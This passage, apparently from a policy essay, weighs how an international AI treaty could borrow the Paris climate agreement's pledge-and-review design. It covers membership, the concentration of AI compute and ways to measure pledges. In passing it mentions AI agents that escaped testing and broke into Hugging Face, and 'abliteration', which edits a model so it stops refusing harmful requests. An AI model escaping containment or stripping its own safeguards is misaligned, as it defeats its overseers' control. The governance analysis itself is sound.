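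A court could go somewhat further by asking how the government reached its decision. Judges in many countries check whether an official considered the relevant evidence, without replacing the official's choice with their own. The climate opinion supports a similar approach, because due diligence requires a state to seek the scientific information it needs to assess a risk (283). A government that chose its threshold without asking its own testing institute, or ignored the institute's answer without explanation, would be vulnerable to challenge.

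Governments have accepted a duty to report accidents before. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, they adopted a convention requiring states to promptly notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them, though each state still set the safety rules for its own reactors. An AI treaty would need to define an incident, which Washington and Beijing had not yet done when they announced the channel between them. One possible definition is any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to systems outside its developer's control.

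A government can't report what its companies hide from it, so the treaty would have to oblige it both to pass on what it knows and to make developers inform it promptly. If the second duty is one of conduct, a company's concealment would not by itself put the state in breach. The Court's opinion also suggests a duty to give advance notice, since due diligence sometimes requires states to notify and consult others about planned activities that create a risk of significant harm (299). For AI, that could mean notifying other states of the largest training runs before they start.

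Review is easiest to enforce when the treaty requires specific acts, such as answering written questions within 60 days, however it protects commercial and military secrets. A general duty to cooperate would leave more to argue about, though the Court did hold, in connection with the duty to cooperate, that a state cannot present its climate effort as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny (306).

Progression is the hardest of the six to judge. If the government raised its threshold to 10^27 FLOP but added a demanding test of biological knowledge, it could call the change progress, just as a state can when it swaps one kind of climate target for another. A rule that no model covered by the old commitment may fall outside the new one would be narrower and easier to apply. Raising the threshold would break that rule whatever the government added elsewhere. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP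 would satisfy it, even though better algorithms let developers build more capable models below that level every year. A treaty would therefore also need to require each new commitment to cover models at least as weak as the weakest ones the last commitment covered when the state filed it.

A duty to explain a retreat would still let governments weaken their commitments, but they would have to do it openly. The Court considered notice and consultation particularly warranted when a state's policy changes significantly affect the collective effort on climate (299). An AI treaty could require six months' notice, written reasons and a meeting at which other governments could respond. A government whose commitment depended on a rival's would then have time to reconsider its own restraint before the rival resumed training. But if the treaty let states withdraw immediately, a government could avoid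 giving notice by leaving.

### When reporting replaces action

Sceptics think binding procedural duties add very little. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* objects that the key obligations on emissions remain voluntary and that the provisions on non-compliance are very weak. Binding the procedure may even make things worse. It is easier to prove that a report is late than that a policy is half-hearted, so officials will take more care over the report. A government can then answer its critics by pointing to its perfect record of compliance with the procedure.

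A state may face few consequences for breaching a procedural duty, as a case that the climate judges cite several times shows. Uruguay authorised pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina without following the agreed procedure for informing its neighbour. In 2010 the Court held that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties but not its substantive duties to protect the river. It decided that this finding was a sufficient remedy, and the mill already operating stayed open. Similarly, an AI laboratory could finish a training run that its government had failed to notify years before a court ruled that failure unlawful.

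It is hard to tell how often reporting displaces action, because nobody can observe whether a given government would have done more or less without the reports.

Reporting on AI should help governments build the capacity to enforce limits. A government that has to list its developers' largest training runs needs a law compelling companies to disclose them and staff who understand the disclosures. It would need the same law and staff to enforce a pause or a cap on training. A country that already has both gains less from reporting, and one with no frontier developers may use scarce experts' time on reports that contain almost no information.

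The effect also depends on what a state has to disclose. A periodic summary of laws and policies is easy for a government to provide, because it can choose the flattering parts. An incident report or a notice that it is retreating from its pledge forces the government to publish something it would rather keep quiet, at a time it did not choose. This makes these duties harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, but it also makes governments more likely to resist them when they negotiate the treaty.

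## Whether the states that matter would join

Governments that resist a treaty's duties can stay out or leave later. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and has left the Paris Agreement twice. An AI treaty would be more vulnerable to such refusals and exits, because frontier AI development is concentrated in far fewer countries than emissions are.

### Kyoto, Paris and the American withdrawals

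By number of parties, Kyoto did almost as well as Paris. The difference lies in how many of them had a target.

| Round | Parties, including the EU | Parties with a target or pledge | Share of global emissions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto, 2008–2012 | 192 | 37 states and the EU | About 25% |
| Kyoto, 2013–2020 | 192 | 37 states and the EU | About 15% |
| Paris, first pledges | 195 at its largest | Nearly all | About 95% |
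| Paris since January 2026 | 194 | Nearly all | Roughly 85% |

The last figure excludes the United States, which produces about 11 per cent of global emissions. Coverage also means less under Paris, because a pledge can be weak. Many parties missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting 2035 targets. By the end of September, only 60 parties, with 63 per cent of global emissions, had submitted or announced theirs, according to the UN Environment Programme.

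Donald Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 1 June 2017. Because of the three-year wait in Article 28, his government could not give notice until 4 November 2019. The withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden accepted the Agreement again on 20 January 2021, his first day in office, and the United States became a party on 19 February. Trump ordered the second withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The three years had already passed, so only the one-year notice period applied, from 27 January 2025 to 27 January 2026.

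No other party left during the United States' first absence from the Paris Agreement. The remaining parties kept the registry, the reporting rules and the reviews running, so Biden could rejoin by depositing a single document. But that absence lasted only 107 days, too short to show much about how the Agreement fares without its second-largest emitter. The current absence is a better test, though it is less than a year old. The UN Environment Programme calculated that it would cancel about 0.1 °C of the recent improvement in projected warming. That is a real loss, but countries still in the treaty produce most of the world's emissions.

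A president could join the Paris Agreement without the Senate and leave it just as easily. Senate approval might not have prevented withdrawal, since the Senate approved the 1992 Convention and Trump announced in January 2026 that the United States would leave that too. Only parties to the Convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a later president would have to rejoin both, and American lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the Convention would require a new Senate vote.

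### How concentrated frontier AI is

The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent, according to estimates from the UN's scientific panel on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites these estimates as evidence of how concentrated AI development is. By comparison, China, the largest emitter, produces about 30 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, the United States 11, India 8, the European Union 6 and Russia 5.

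A standard measure of how widely emissions or AI supercomputers are spread across countries is 1 divided by the sum of the countries' squared shares. Ten countries with equal shares would score 10. Emissions score roughly 8, if the EU counts as one country, and AI supercomputers score 1.7. In Harstad's model, self-set pledges beat a strict bargain only when many states matter, so the low score for AI counts against pledge-and-review.

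Model development is somewhat less lopsided. Stanford's AI Index found that American organisations produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese ones 15 and European ones 3. Many of those models were some way behind the frontier, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest closed models, are all American, and Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models.

The supercomputer figures omit smaller clusters. They also list machines by location, so they don't count computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad as China's. Still, the margin is large enough that even substantial errors would not eliminate it. If the United States left an AI treaty that every other country had joined, the treaty would cover about a quarter of this computing power, or a tenth if China left as well.

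### What the United States and China have signed

The table lists the main international texts on AI since 2023, apart from the Council of Europe's convention. The last column shows the share of supercomputing power in the signatory states, using the panel's 2026 shares throughout. Some entries are ranges because it is unclear which of the other countries hold the remaining 10 per cent.

| Text | Date | Governments that signed | United States | China | Computing power covered |
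|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Yes | Yes | 90% or more |
| Paris AI summit statement | 11 February 2025 | About 60, including the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | 15–25% |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | More than 80 states and organisations | Yes | Yes | 90% or more |
| Treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July 2026 | 29 states | No | Yes | 15–25% |
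| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | 20 states and the European Commission | No | No | 10% or less |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | 9 November 2026 | 9 states | No | No | 10% or less |
| Antalya AI Pledge | 16 November 2026 | 11 states | No | No | 10% or less |

Press counts of these signatories often differ from the official lists. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 countries for the Call for Control. The official text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), has 22 names from 20 states and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies for the November text. The official list in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government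 of the Netherlands, 2026) has nine governments and nine companies, including Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, which the article leaves out. Discover Magazine (2026) named eleven governments for the Antalya pledge just after the climate talks ended.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have signed only the broadest texts. At Bletchley, governments agreed that frontier AI might cause serious harm and that they should study the risks together, but no signatory promised to limit anything. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that a Chinese vice-minister offered to contribute to "an international mechanism with global participation". The Call for Control is more specific, and neither country has signed it. Its signatories want mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution that could set standards and bring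 states together when models cross capability thresholds.

But absence from a list is weak evidence of opposition. Britain, France, Japan and India also stayed out of the Call in September. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggested that some of the absent governments might prefer to launch their own text, and noted that the British prime minister wanted to work through the G20 during Britain's 2027 presidency. Seven weeks later, France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration, and Britain, France and Japan all signed it.

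China has signed four of the seven texts, including a treaty, which suggests that it would probably join a universal treaty if it could write its own commitment. But it may prefer its own organisation, based in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian countries as founding members, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. No G7 country is a member, so if China put its effort there, other governments would have less reason to expect much from China in a wider treaty.

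The United States is the harder case, although a self-set pledge would require almost nothing new of it. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The United States could submit that order as its national AI commitment and satisfy a treaty that let each state set its own pledge, so the terms of the pledge can't be the main obstacle. American officials object to the international institution around it, as they showed when they insisted that their AI dialogue with China must not lead to global governance.

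That objection does not apply to every kind of coalition. The United States leads Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, which had 24 signatories after its June summit. Another 34 countries joined the United States in a statement supporting AI-driven growth. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, took part in the Paris meeting in November, though his government did not sign. The negotiations could also outlast the current administration. The Paris Agreement took four years from the Durban mandate, so if governments started on an AI treaty in 2027, they might well finish it under Trump's successor, who takes office in January 2029.

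Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not. Developers that sign commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control", including during training. The US government has not promised as much to any other government. These companies also develop a large share of frontier AI, while the states that signed have almost none of it. Google and Meta did not sign, and nobody has a duty to check whether the companies that did are keeping their word. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had nothing against the contents, but that the arrangement would never work without people to follow them up. A treaty would give that job to governments, but each government can compel only the companies within its reach. If the United States stayed out, most of the companies that matter would answer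 to no government under the treaty.

### The case against inviting everyone

Under pledge-and-review, 188 of 190 states could promise outside testing, strict security and prompt reporting of accidents, while the United States and China submitted a summary of existing policy. A stocktake could then report either that 99 per cent of members had made strong commitments or that strong commitments covered 10 per cent of computing power. Officials and journalists would probably repeat the first figure, since it is easy to understand and makes nearly every member look good.

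A second drawback of universal membership is its effect on the agenda. In the consultations before this summer's UN dialogue on AI, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That is a reasonable priority for a country without enough computers or trained staff. But most of the votes in a universal treaty would belong to governments whose main interest is access to AI, and negotiations might focus on money and technology transfer, as climate conferences often do. If the conference also worked by consensus, as the UN climate talks do, any of the 190 members could hold up a rule on training runs that only two or three of them will ever apply.

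A small treaty avoids both problems. The United States and China could agree on a limit between themselves, as Washington and Moscow did in the START treaty, and invite others later. But until others joined, the treaty would control only what happens in those two countries.

### Why the other states still matter

Neither the United States nor China alone controls the supply chain for advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has refused since 2019 to let it sell them to China. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory they use. A treaty that relied on counting or tracking chips would need the participation of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea more than that of most G20 members.

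A universal treaty would have trouble including Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN and can't join the Paris Agreement. If the treaty were open only to UN members, it would leave out the place where most of the chips are made. Pax Silica dealt with this by having Taiwan endorse its principles in a separate joint statement. An AI treaty could do something similar, if China tolerated it.

A developer whose government orders a pause could rent machines abroad, and a single host country that didn't check who was renting them would be enough to undo the pause. Promises by host countries are therefore worth much more when nearly all of them join. This is the best argument for wide membership, and unlike the climate argument, it doesn't depend on adding up countries' contributions.

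Governments with large markets also have some influence. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, and sets extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But a company can keep a model off the European market, and market rules do little to constrain a model that its developer uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

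Open-weight models weaken the claim that only two states matter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. If that gap also holds for dangerous abilities, which is less certain, models with those abilities will be available to download about four months after closed models first have them. Anyone with enough hardware could then run them in any country and remove their safeguards. The Paris Declaration acknowledges this risk and mentions "abliteration", a way of editing a model's parameters so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

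Most strong open-weight models come from companies in China and the United States. Those two governments can decide whether a company publishes such a model, while the other 190 can only deal with the consequences. Pledges from the 190 are therefore useful mainly for controlling chips, hosting and misuse, and can't replace commitments from China and the United States.

One compromise is to let every state join and require all of them to report incidents, but to place duties about training only on those with large data centres or frontier developers. The treaty would take effect only once the United States, China and the main chip producers had joined, and its stocktake would publish the share of computing power covered alongside the number of pledges. Another route, which Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council in September, is to start with narrow agreements that every member could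 support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. Wide membership would then be easier to achieve, but most signatures would change little, since few governments want to use AI this way.

### What a state without a frontier developer could pledge

A country with cheap hydropower, several large foreign-owned data centres and no frontier developer can't promise to test its own frontier models, but it can promise to know who is training models on its territory. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days on chips that each deliver about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. That is some 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for three months and drawing roughly 45 megawatts. Neither the data centre's operator nor the electricity company could overlook a customer of that size.

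The country's commitment could therefore contain four promises:

- to license every data centre above a stated size;
- to make operators identify any customer who rents enough chips for such a run, and ask what the chips are for;
- to notify the customer's home government and the treaty secretariat before the run starts;
- to refuse the run if the home government has ordered a halt.

Only the refusal involves restraint, and only when another government has ordered a pause. The first three would still make it possible to check a pause. However, the operator can see how many chips a customer uses but may not be able to tell whether the customer is training a new model or running an old one for users. A developer could also split a training run between hosts in three countries and stay below the threshold in each. The secretariat would notice only if all three reported the customer in the same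 format.

Countries in the chip supply chain could pledge to report how many chips or chip-making machines they export and to whom, and to stop servicing equipment that turns up somewhere undeclared. Governments with neither chips nor data centres have less to offer, but they could name an official foreign governments can reach at any hour about an incident, report harm that foreign models cause at home, and buy AI for hospitals and power grids only if independent specialists have tested it. A country such as Sierra Leone, which signed both the Paris Declaration and the Antalya pledge, might fit its whole pledge on two pages. If it had no data centre above the threshold, it could say so in one line and update it when that changed.

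Many of these governments would need help, and those without testers could rely on another country's institute. There is some movement in that direction. In the UK government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries agreed in November to deepen cooperation on computing power, AI security and international governance. Norway has no frontier developer, and Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models.

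A state could also promise never to allow certain training runs on its territory. If the state has no developers, the promise adds no depth to the treaty at first, but it may matter a good deal later, when a company looking for a permissive host makes the state an attractive offer. Latin American governments did something like this in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which banned nuclear weapons from the region when most of them had no means of building any. But the promises that mattered most were those of Argentina and Brazil, which had serious nuclear programmes, and they did not bring the treaty fully into force for themselves until 1994, long after most states with less to give up had joined.

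## What an AI pledge would measure, and whether pledges could be compared

If one state pledges to license its data centres, another to report its chip exports and a third to cap training runs, nobody can say which has promised the most. Climate negotiators have had an easier version of this problem for ten years, because nearly all their pledges concern greenhouse gases, which scientists can convert into tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Even so, governments write their pledges in several different ways, and outsiders struggle to compare them.

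### Four ways to promise a cut

| Kind of target | Example | What an outsider needs to turn it into tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut from a base year | Canada: 40–45% below 2005 by 2030 | Emissions in 2005 |
| Cut in intensity | India: emissions per unit of GDP 45% below 2005 by 2030 | Emissions and GDP in 2005, and GDP in 2030 |
| Cut from a peak | China: 7–10% below its peak by 2035 | How high the peak was |
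| Cut from business as usual | Liberia: 64% below business as usual by 2035 | The government's forecast for 2035 |

*UN Sees World's Emissions Falling 10% by 2035* (Insurance Journal, 2025) gives the Chinese target, and *NDC洞察系列*, from a UN Development Programme series on NDCs, gives the Liberian one.

Even the size of a plain percentage cut depends on the year a government counts from. If a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990, 125 million in 2005 and 110 million in 2013, a target of 75 million tonnes is 25 per cent below its 1990 level, 40 per cent below its 2005 level and 32 per cent below its 2013 level. The European Union counts from 1990, Canada from 2005 and Japan from 2013.

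An intensity target can allow emissions to rise. If a government promises to cut emissions per unit of GDP by 30 per cent over ten years and the economy grows by 6 per cent a year, emissions rise by a quarter. If the economy grows by 3 per cent a year, they fall by 6 per cent. China's 2035 target is measured from a future peak, so each extra tonne emitted at the peak lets it emit at least 0.9 tonnes more in 2035. Under a business-as-usual target, the government makes the forecast and gains from setting it high. A 64 per cent cut leaves 72 million tonnes if the forecast is 200 million, but 54 million if it is 150 million.

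NDCs also vary in what they cover. The UNFCCC (2024) synthesis found that 81 per cent of parties had targets for their whole economy. Every NDC covered carbon dioxide, but only 26 per cent covered nitrogen trifluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas used in making electronics.

### What the Katowice rules fixed

At Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, the parties adopted rules on what an NDC must explain, in UNFCCC's *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21* (2018). From its second NDC onwards, each party "shall" provide information under seven headings:

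- the reference point, such as a base year, with its value and the source of the data;
- the period the pledge covers;
- the sectors and gases it covers;
- how the government prepared it;
- the assumptions and methods behind it;
- why the government considers it fair and ambitious;
- how it contributes to the Convention's objective.

A state with a business-as-usual target therefore has to explain how it built its forecast, including the data and models, and when it might revise the figures. When it measures its progress, it must use methods that the UN's climate science panel has assessed, where they exist, and keep the same definitions and baselines from pledge to report. It can adjust a baseline to reflect better data, but not to make the target easier to meet. It must also explain why it leaves out any source of emissions, and it must keep counting any source it has already included.

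These rules made it easier to compare a state's pledge with its later reports. They did much less to make one state's pledge comparable with another's, because each government could still choose its kind of target. The seven headings also apply only "as applicable", and the World Resources Institute's *2.1. Technical Details* explains that each party decides which items apply to its own NDC. The parties postponed deciding what features an NDC must have until 2024, and in Antalya in 2026 they postponed it again. They did not settle the length of pledges until 2021. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–18 June 2026* (2026) gives the length as ten years, with an update every five. The parties will start reviewing the information rules in 2027 and aim to decide on any changes in 2028.

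By 18 November 2026, 167 parties had communicated new NDCs, according to UNFCCC's *DRAFT TEXT* (2026), a draft decision that COP31 did not adopt. No official body ranks them, but outside groups such as Climate Action Tracker do. They can because every kind of target can be converted into tonnes of emissions. For the same reason, the UNFCCC secretariat can calculate the emissions that each NDC implies for a given year, and it publishes the result as a range.

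AI has no equivalent of the tonne. Negotiators could choose among at least six substitutes, and each would measure something different.

### Training compute

Training compute is the most popular candidate measure because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because it leaves physical traces. Developers know how much they used, and data centre operators can estimate it from how many chips ran and for how long. Foreign governments can make a rougher estimate from chip sales and electricity use. Scholefield and colleagues describe several alternatives that researchers have considered. A model's number of parameters is harder to monitor, nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data, and developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

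States would first have to agree on which compute to count. Developers usually train a model on a huge body of text and then train it further, for example by rewarding good answers. Researchers disagree about whether a threshold should include the further training, or the compute a model uses when it answers questions. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the first stage and 4 × 10^25 in the second, a government that counts only the first stage could report a run below 10^26 FLOP, while one that counts both could report a run above it.

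Even with a common counting rule, a fixed compute cap would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run at the cap *C* will achieve after *t* years what would have required *C* × *g^t* at the start. Suppose *C* is 10^26 FLOP and *g* is 3, which matches the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. After three years, a run at the cap could achieve what would have required 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP when the state made its pledge.

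The rate of algorithmic improvement is uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated, from data ending in 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei guessed that the gain was about fourfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | What a cap of 10^26 allows after 3 years | After 5 years |
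|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Halving every 14 months | 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 |
| 3 times | Close to halving every 8 months | 2.7 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^28 |
| 4 times | Amodei's guess | 6.4 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| 5.3 times | Halving every 5 months | 1.5 × 10^28 | 4.1 × 10^29 |

After five years, the highest estimate is about 200 times the lowest. The table may also overstate how fast a cap erodes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that much of the past gain from better algorithms depended on the size of the training run, so small models improved far more slowly than the usual figures imply. If so, developers under a cap would gain less from new algorithms than developers free to expand.

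A treaty could lower the cap every year to compensate. Miotti and Wasil, whose proposal Scholefield and colleagues review, want states to meet in Geneva at least once a year to reassess the threshold. At a threefold yearly gain, the cap would have to fall from 10^26 to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. A three-month run at the lowered cap would need about 1,200 H100 chips instead of 32,000, so inspectors would have many more places to check and the cap would affect many more companies.

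A developer can also meet a compute cap by training a model just below it without any testing. Adding up compute across states isn't useful, because a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP won't produce the model that one run of 10^26 would. For the worst risks, the most important number is the size of the largest run anywhere.

### Chips, money and tests

Total computing capacity is the stock of AI chips in a country, weighted by their speed. Of the six candidates, it is the easiest for rivals to check, using export records, chipmakers' accounts, electricity supply and satellite pictures of data centres. It can also be added up across countries, since a chip does the same work in Texas as in Shanghai. But it measures what a country could do with its chips, and most of those uses have little to do with danger. At a realistic speed, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^27 calculations in a year, enough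 for twelve training runs of 10^26 FLOP, but they could also spend the year answering customers' questions. A state that promised to freeze its capacity could therefore move chips from answering questions to training without breaking its promise.

Safety spending can be added up across states because money is a common unit, but the total would be a poor measure of how safe anyone is. A government could promise that its developers will spend a tenth of their research budgets on safety. Auditors could check the accounts, but they couldn't easily check whether the money went on safety. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces risk, but it also makes the model easier to sell, so a company could count work it would have done anyway. Climate finance has the same weakness. Rich countries reported $83.3 billion of it for 2020, but Oxfam calculated that it was worth at most $24.5 billion,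 partly because the countries had counted loans at their full value. Under a percentage pledge, a company could also double its safety spending while doubling what it spends on making models more powerful.

The share of models that outsiders have tested seems a more relevant measure, but only the developer knows the total number of models. A testing institute can confirm only which ones it has examined. A company that had nine small models tested and kept its strongest one untested for internal use could truthfully report 90 per cent, or 100 per cent if the pledge covered only released models. It could also raise the figure by counting every minor update as a new model. A two-day test counts as much as a two-month test, and a test counts even if the company ignored the results. Averaging these shares across countries would be worse, because a country with twenty harmless models, all tested,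 would hide a country with one untested model at the frontier.

The Paris Declaration could make the depth of testing easier to compare. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing methods and results, according to the Government of the Netherlands. They also committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models. If they carry this out, a reader could see whether two countries' "tested" models went through similar tests. The declaration lets each state and its developers determine the denominator, the number of models that should have been tested.

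### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold comes closest to what people worry about, and companies already use such thresholds. The commitments developers made at the Seoul summit, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), let each company define a threshold by a model's abilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards, the setting where people use it, or other factors. Companies were supposed to tell outsiders how they chose their thresholds, but they did not have to choose the same ones.

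Three of the signatories ended up with the following thresholds:

| Company and document | Biological and chemical weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" level | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
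| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds to expected harm on a severe scale, judged in set scenarios | Can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI algorithms, at about the same cost |

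In the weapons column, all three companies are worried about novices, but they measure different things. OpenAI's threshold depends on whether a novice can make the threat, while Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's also depend on how much damage would follow. A model that helped a student make a toxin capable of killing a few people might cross OpenAI's threshold but neither of the others. The baseline matters as much. A modern model gives a novice a great deal of help compared with the tools of 2021, but it may add little compared with the free models that anyone could download last month. A company that changed its baseline could therefore move from above a threshold to below it without changing the model.

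The thresholds in the research column are even harder to compare. OpenAI's High level describes a good assistant, while the other two companies describe a replacement for whole teams, so a model should cross OpenAI's threshold much earlier. OpenAI's higher level, "Critical", is closer to theirs. One test for it is achieving a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. But that test measures speed rather than labour, which is what Google's threshold measures, and a model could replace a whole team without speeding up the work much if researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips.

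OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind has one, and Anthropic's policy in 2025 had no formal threshold. The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at its High threshold, and during development as well at Critical, while Anthropic has tied any pause to its lead over competitors. So if three governments adopted their companies' thresholds as national AI commitments, and each reported that no model had crossed one, the same report would mean something different in each country.

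Some of the obstacles to comparing pledges can be removed. Testers could run the same tests, with the same tools and number of attempts, on one model from each company, and publish the scores next to each company's thresholds. Readers could then see which thresholds a given score would cross. The Paris Declaration's standard format should apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, though not to Google, which did not sign. Under the Seoul text, thresholds "should align with relevant international agreements" to which the company's home government belongs. If a treaty defined one threshold for help with biological weapons, companies that signed in Seoul would already have accepted in principle that theirs should match.

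Even with common tests, governments and developers could meet a threshold pledge without improving safety. A government could set the threshold at a level no model will reach for years, or raise it when one gets close. A developer could test its model superficially and conclude that it lacks an ability a determined user would quickly find. Only testers with full access to the model can check for that. Threshold pledges also cannot be added together, because restraint in some states does not offset a dangerous model in another.

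### Incidents reported

Incidents are easy to count once a state has learned of them. Victims and journalists provide an outside check on incidents that damage other people, but if a model escapes from a test and does nothing harmful, only its developer may know. A rise in reports may mean that models have become more dangerous, that more people are using them, or that companies have become more honest.

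The count also depends on how a reporting rule defines a single incident. The rule could count the Hugging Face break-in as one incident, as two if the escape from the test is separate, or as 700 if each agent that joined the attack counts as one. The signatories of the Paris Declaration have so far only recognised the value of aligning their classifications. A shared classification would at least make it possible to add together the numbers from different states.

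Incident reports provide valuable information, but a pledge to reduce their number would reward concealment. A state that promised to halve its reported incidents could do so most easily by investigating less. Incident reporting therefore works better as a duty for everyone than as the target of a national pledge.

### Three pledges to rank

The three pledges below are invented. Each sounds serious, and a summit communiqué could describe all of them as "strict limits on frontier AI".

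| State | Pledge | What a reader would need to know to rank it |
|---|---|---|
| A | No company will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP before 2031 | The largest run that anyone planned; whether later training and runs abroad count |
| B | A public institute will test every frontier model before release | Which models count; how long the tests take; whether the institute can block a release |
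| C | No company will release a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided until safeguards are ready | Which test and score decide the matter; how close existing models are; which safeguards are enough |

The pledges could be compared by how many months each delays what developers would otherwise have done. Suppose first that nobody in State A planned a run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, that State B's tests hold back each release by two months, and that State C's best model is about to reach its threshold but the safeguards will take another year. State C's pledge then causes a delay of twelve months, State B's two months, and State A's none.

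Different facts about A and C would reverse the order, even with the wording of the pledges unchanged. Suppose a company in State A had planned a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for January 2028. Under the cap, it has to wait until better algorithms let 10^26 FLOP do the same work, which takes about eighteen months at a threefold yearly gain. Suppose also that State C's safeguards are ready before any model reaches the threshold. A's delay is then the longest, B's is still two months and C's is zero. A's figure is uncertain, because the range of efficiency estimates puts it anywhere between one year and nearly three.

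Months of delay have other weaknesses as a substitute for tonnes. The baseline is as hard to observe as business-as-usual emissions, and a delay that a company spends fixing a dangerous fault counts the same as one it wastes. If State B's institute found a fault that would have let a model attack hospitals, two months would be a very poor measure of the benefit. The delays also affect different activities. B and C restrict only release, so a developer there could use a dangerous model internally indefinitely, whereas A's cap applies as soon as training starts. Someone mainly worried about models escaping from laboratories would prefer A in the second case and have little reason to prefer any of them in the first.

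A rulebook like Katowice's could easily supply some of the missing information by requiring every state to define its terms, name its tests and say whether internal models count. These requirements should not be qualified by "as applicable", at least for states with frontier developers. State A's pledge can't be judged without the size of the largest planned training run, but that would be harder to require because a company would regard it as one of its most valuable secrets.

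The treaty could also require every state to give its limit on training compute, its testing rule and its capability threshold, with "none" as a permitted answer for each. Readers still couldn't convert testing time into FLOP, but they could compare pledges item by item. If two states counted compute in the same way, a cap of 10^25 FLOP per training run would be stricter than a cap of 10^26. If the state with the lower cap also had longer tests and a lower capability threshold, its whole pledge would be stricter on paper. If one state were stricter on compute and the other on testing, nobody could rank the two pledges without first deciding which mattered more.

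## Whether AI safety can have a collective goal like the temperature limit

Even if nobody can rank AI pledges, governments might be able to tell whether the pledges add up to enough. Climate negotiators can do this because the Paris Agreement states its collective goal in degrees, which scientists can convert into tonnes of emissions. AI safety has no obvious goal of that kind.

### From degrees to tonnes

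Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that warming depends mainly on the total amount people have ever emitted. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, plotted warming against cumulative emissions since 1850 and got nearly a straight line. Open Risk Manual's *Transient Climate Response to Cumulative CO2 Emissions* gives the IPCC's best estimate of the slope as 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

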